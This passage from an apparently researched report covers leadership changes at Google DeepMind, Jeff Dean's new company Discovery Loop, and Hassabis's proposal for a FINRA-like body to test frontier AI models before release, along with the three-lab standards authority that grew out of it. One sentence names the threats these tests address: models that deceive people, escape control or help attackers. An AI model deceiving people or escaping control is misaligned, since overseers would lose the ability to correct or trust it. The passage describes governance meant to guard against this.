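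Hassabis may have wanted the change, and he may have more influence with fewer duties. He is now Alphabet's chief scientist, which gives him a role across the group, and he says he expects AGI soon. But any trust he built with Pichai was personal, so Kavukcuoglu will have to earn his own, and no rule obliges Pichai to listen to either of them.

### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean left on the same day to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific research, starting with machine learning research. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* lists three co-founders from Google: Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean. The idea for the company was formed only weeks earlier.

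The four quickly got much of what DeepMind's founders had sought for six years. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, as Inflection was, and Google doesn't control it. Two venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, led its first funding round, and a partner at Radical joined the board. Alphabet bought a stake of undisclosed size. Google will supply the computing power for the first year and wants a joint research programme on machine learning systems.

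Google had refused DeepMind a partial spin-out, in which it would also have kept a share, but it had more to lose in that case. Dean and his colleagues took no laboratory with them, and the models they had built stayed at Google. They were also leaving anyway, so Google could only choose whether to have a stake in their company. DeepMind's founders, who had not left, were asking Google to release about a thousand people and the technology those people had made.

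Discovery Loop may be less independent than it looks, since it will depend on Google for computing in its first year and on its investors after that. It is also not a model for governing AGI, as none of the reports mentions outside trustees or a safety charter, and Dean has said he left for the sake of scientific freedom. No source connects his departure with the Pentagon contract, although Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon and Turner had urged him to oppose the contract.

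### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

A few weeks before he stepped aside, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create an outside body to test the most advanced AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by brokerage firms that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would define a "frontier" model by its scores on a set of benchmarks. Laboratories would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

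The essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry would provide most of the money.

Although he had concluded that an independent board would probably fail in a crisis, part of this plan follows from his earlier views. He had objected to rules fixed years in advance, and this body would revise its tests, perhaps every quarter, and retire those that had become too easy. A public body would also avoid some weaknesses of a board at DeepMind. Google could not dismiss its members by shareholder vote, and if the tests became compulsory, a laboratory that failed one would not lose ground to a rival that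 had skipped it.

The doubt about people is harder to answer. Directors who might give way to Google could also give way to several laboratories, especially if those laboratories funded the body and employed most of the experts it wanted to hire. Legal authority would help them resist, but Hassabis's point was about how people behave under pressure, and he hasn't explained why these directors would behave better. The simplest explanation is that he never stopped believing in outside oversight and gave up only on getting it from Google, although his public remarks about boards went further than that.

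The proposal also covers only part of what DeepMind's founders had wanted. It deals with models that are dangerous because they deceive people, escape control or help attackers. It would not address Suleyman's main concern, that a safe and obedient AGI would make its owner too powerful, because Google could pass every test and still keep sole control of the technology.

Still, Hassabis had more success with this idea than with any known attempt to restrain Google from inside. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratories' leaders before he published it. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a plan that grew out of his, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis,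 who had reportedly turned down a safety pact with OpenAI in 2019, was now asking all the leading laboratories to agree to slow down together if necessary.

The version they are building lacks government oversight, which was the strongest part of his proposal. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A draft White House order had stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, said that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

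The working group had considered some independent-minded people for scientific adviser, including Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, but had not approached everyone on its list. It was also still debating whether the new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, should test models itself or leave that to a government centre that already does some testing. The authority's planned work includes standards for testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents and certification of outside auditors, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. FINRA, backed by federal law, can fine a brokerage firm or expel it from the industry. Unless the three companies sign a contract giving the authority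 similar powers, any of them could ignore an unwelcome result and release the model anyway. By early December 2026 they had not announced a launch.
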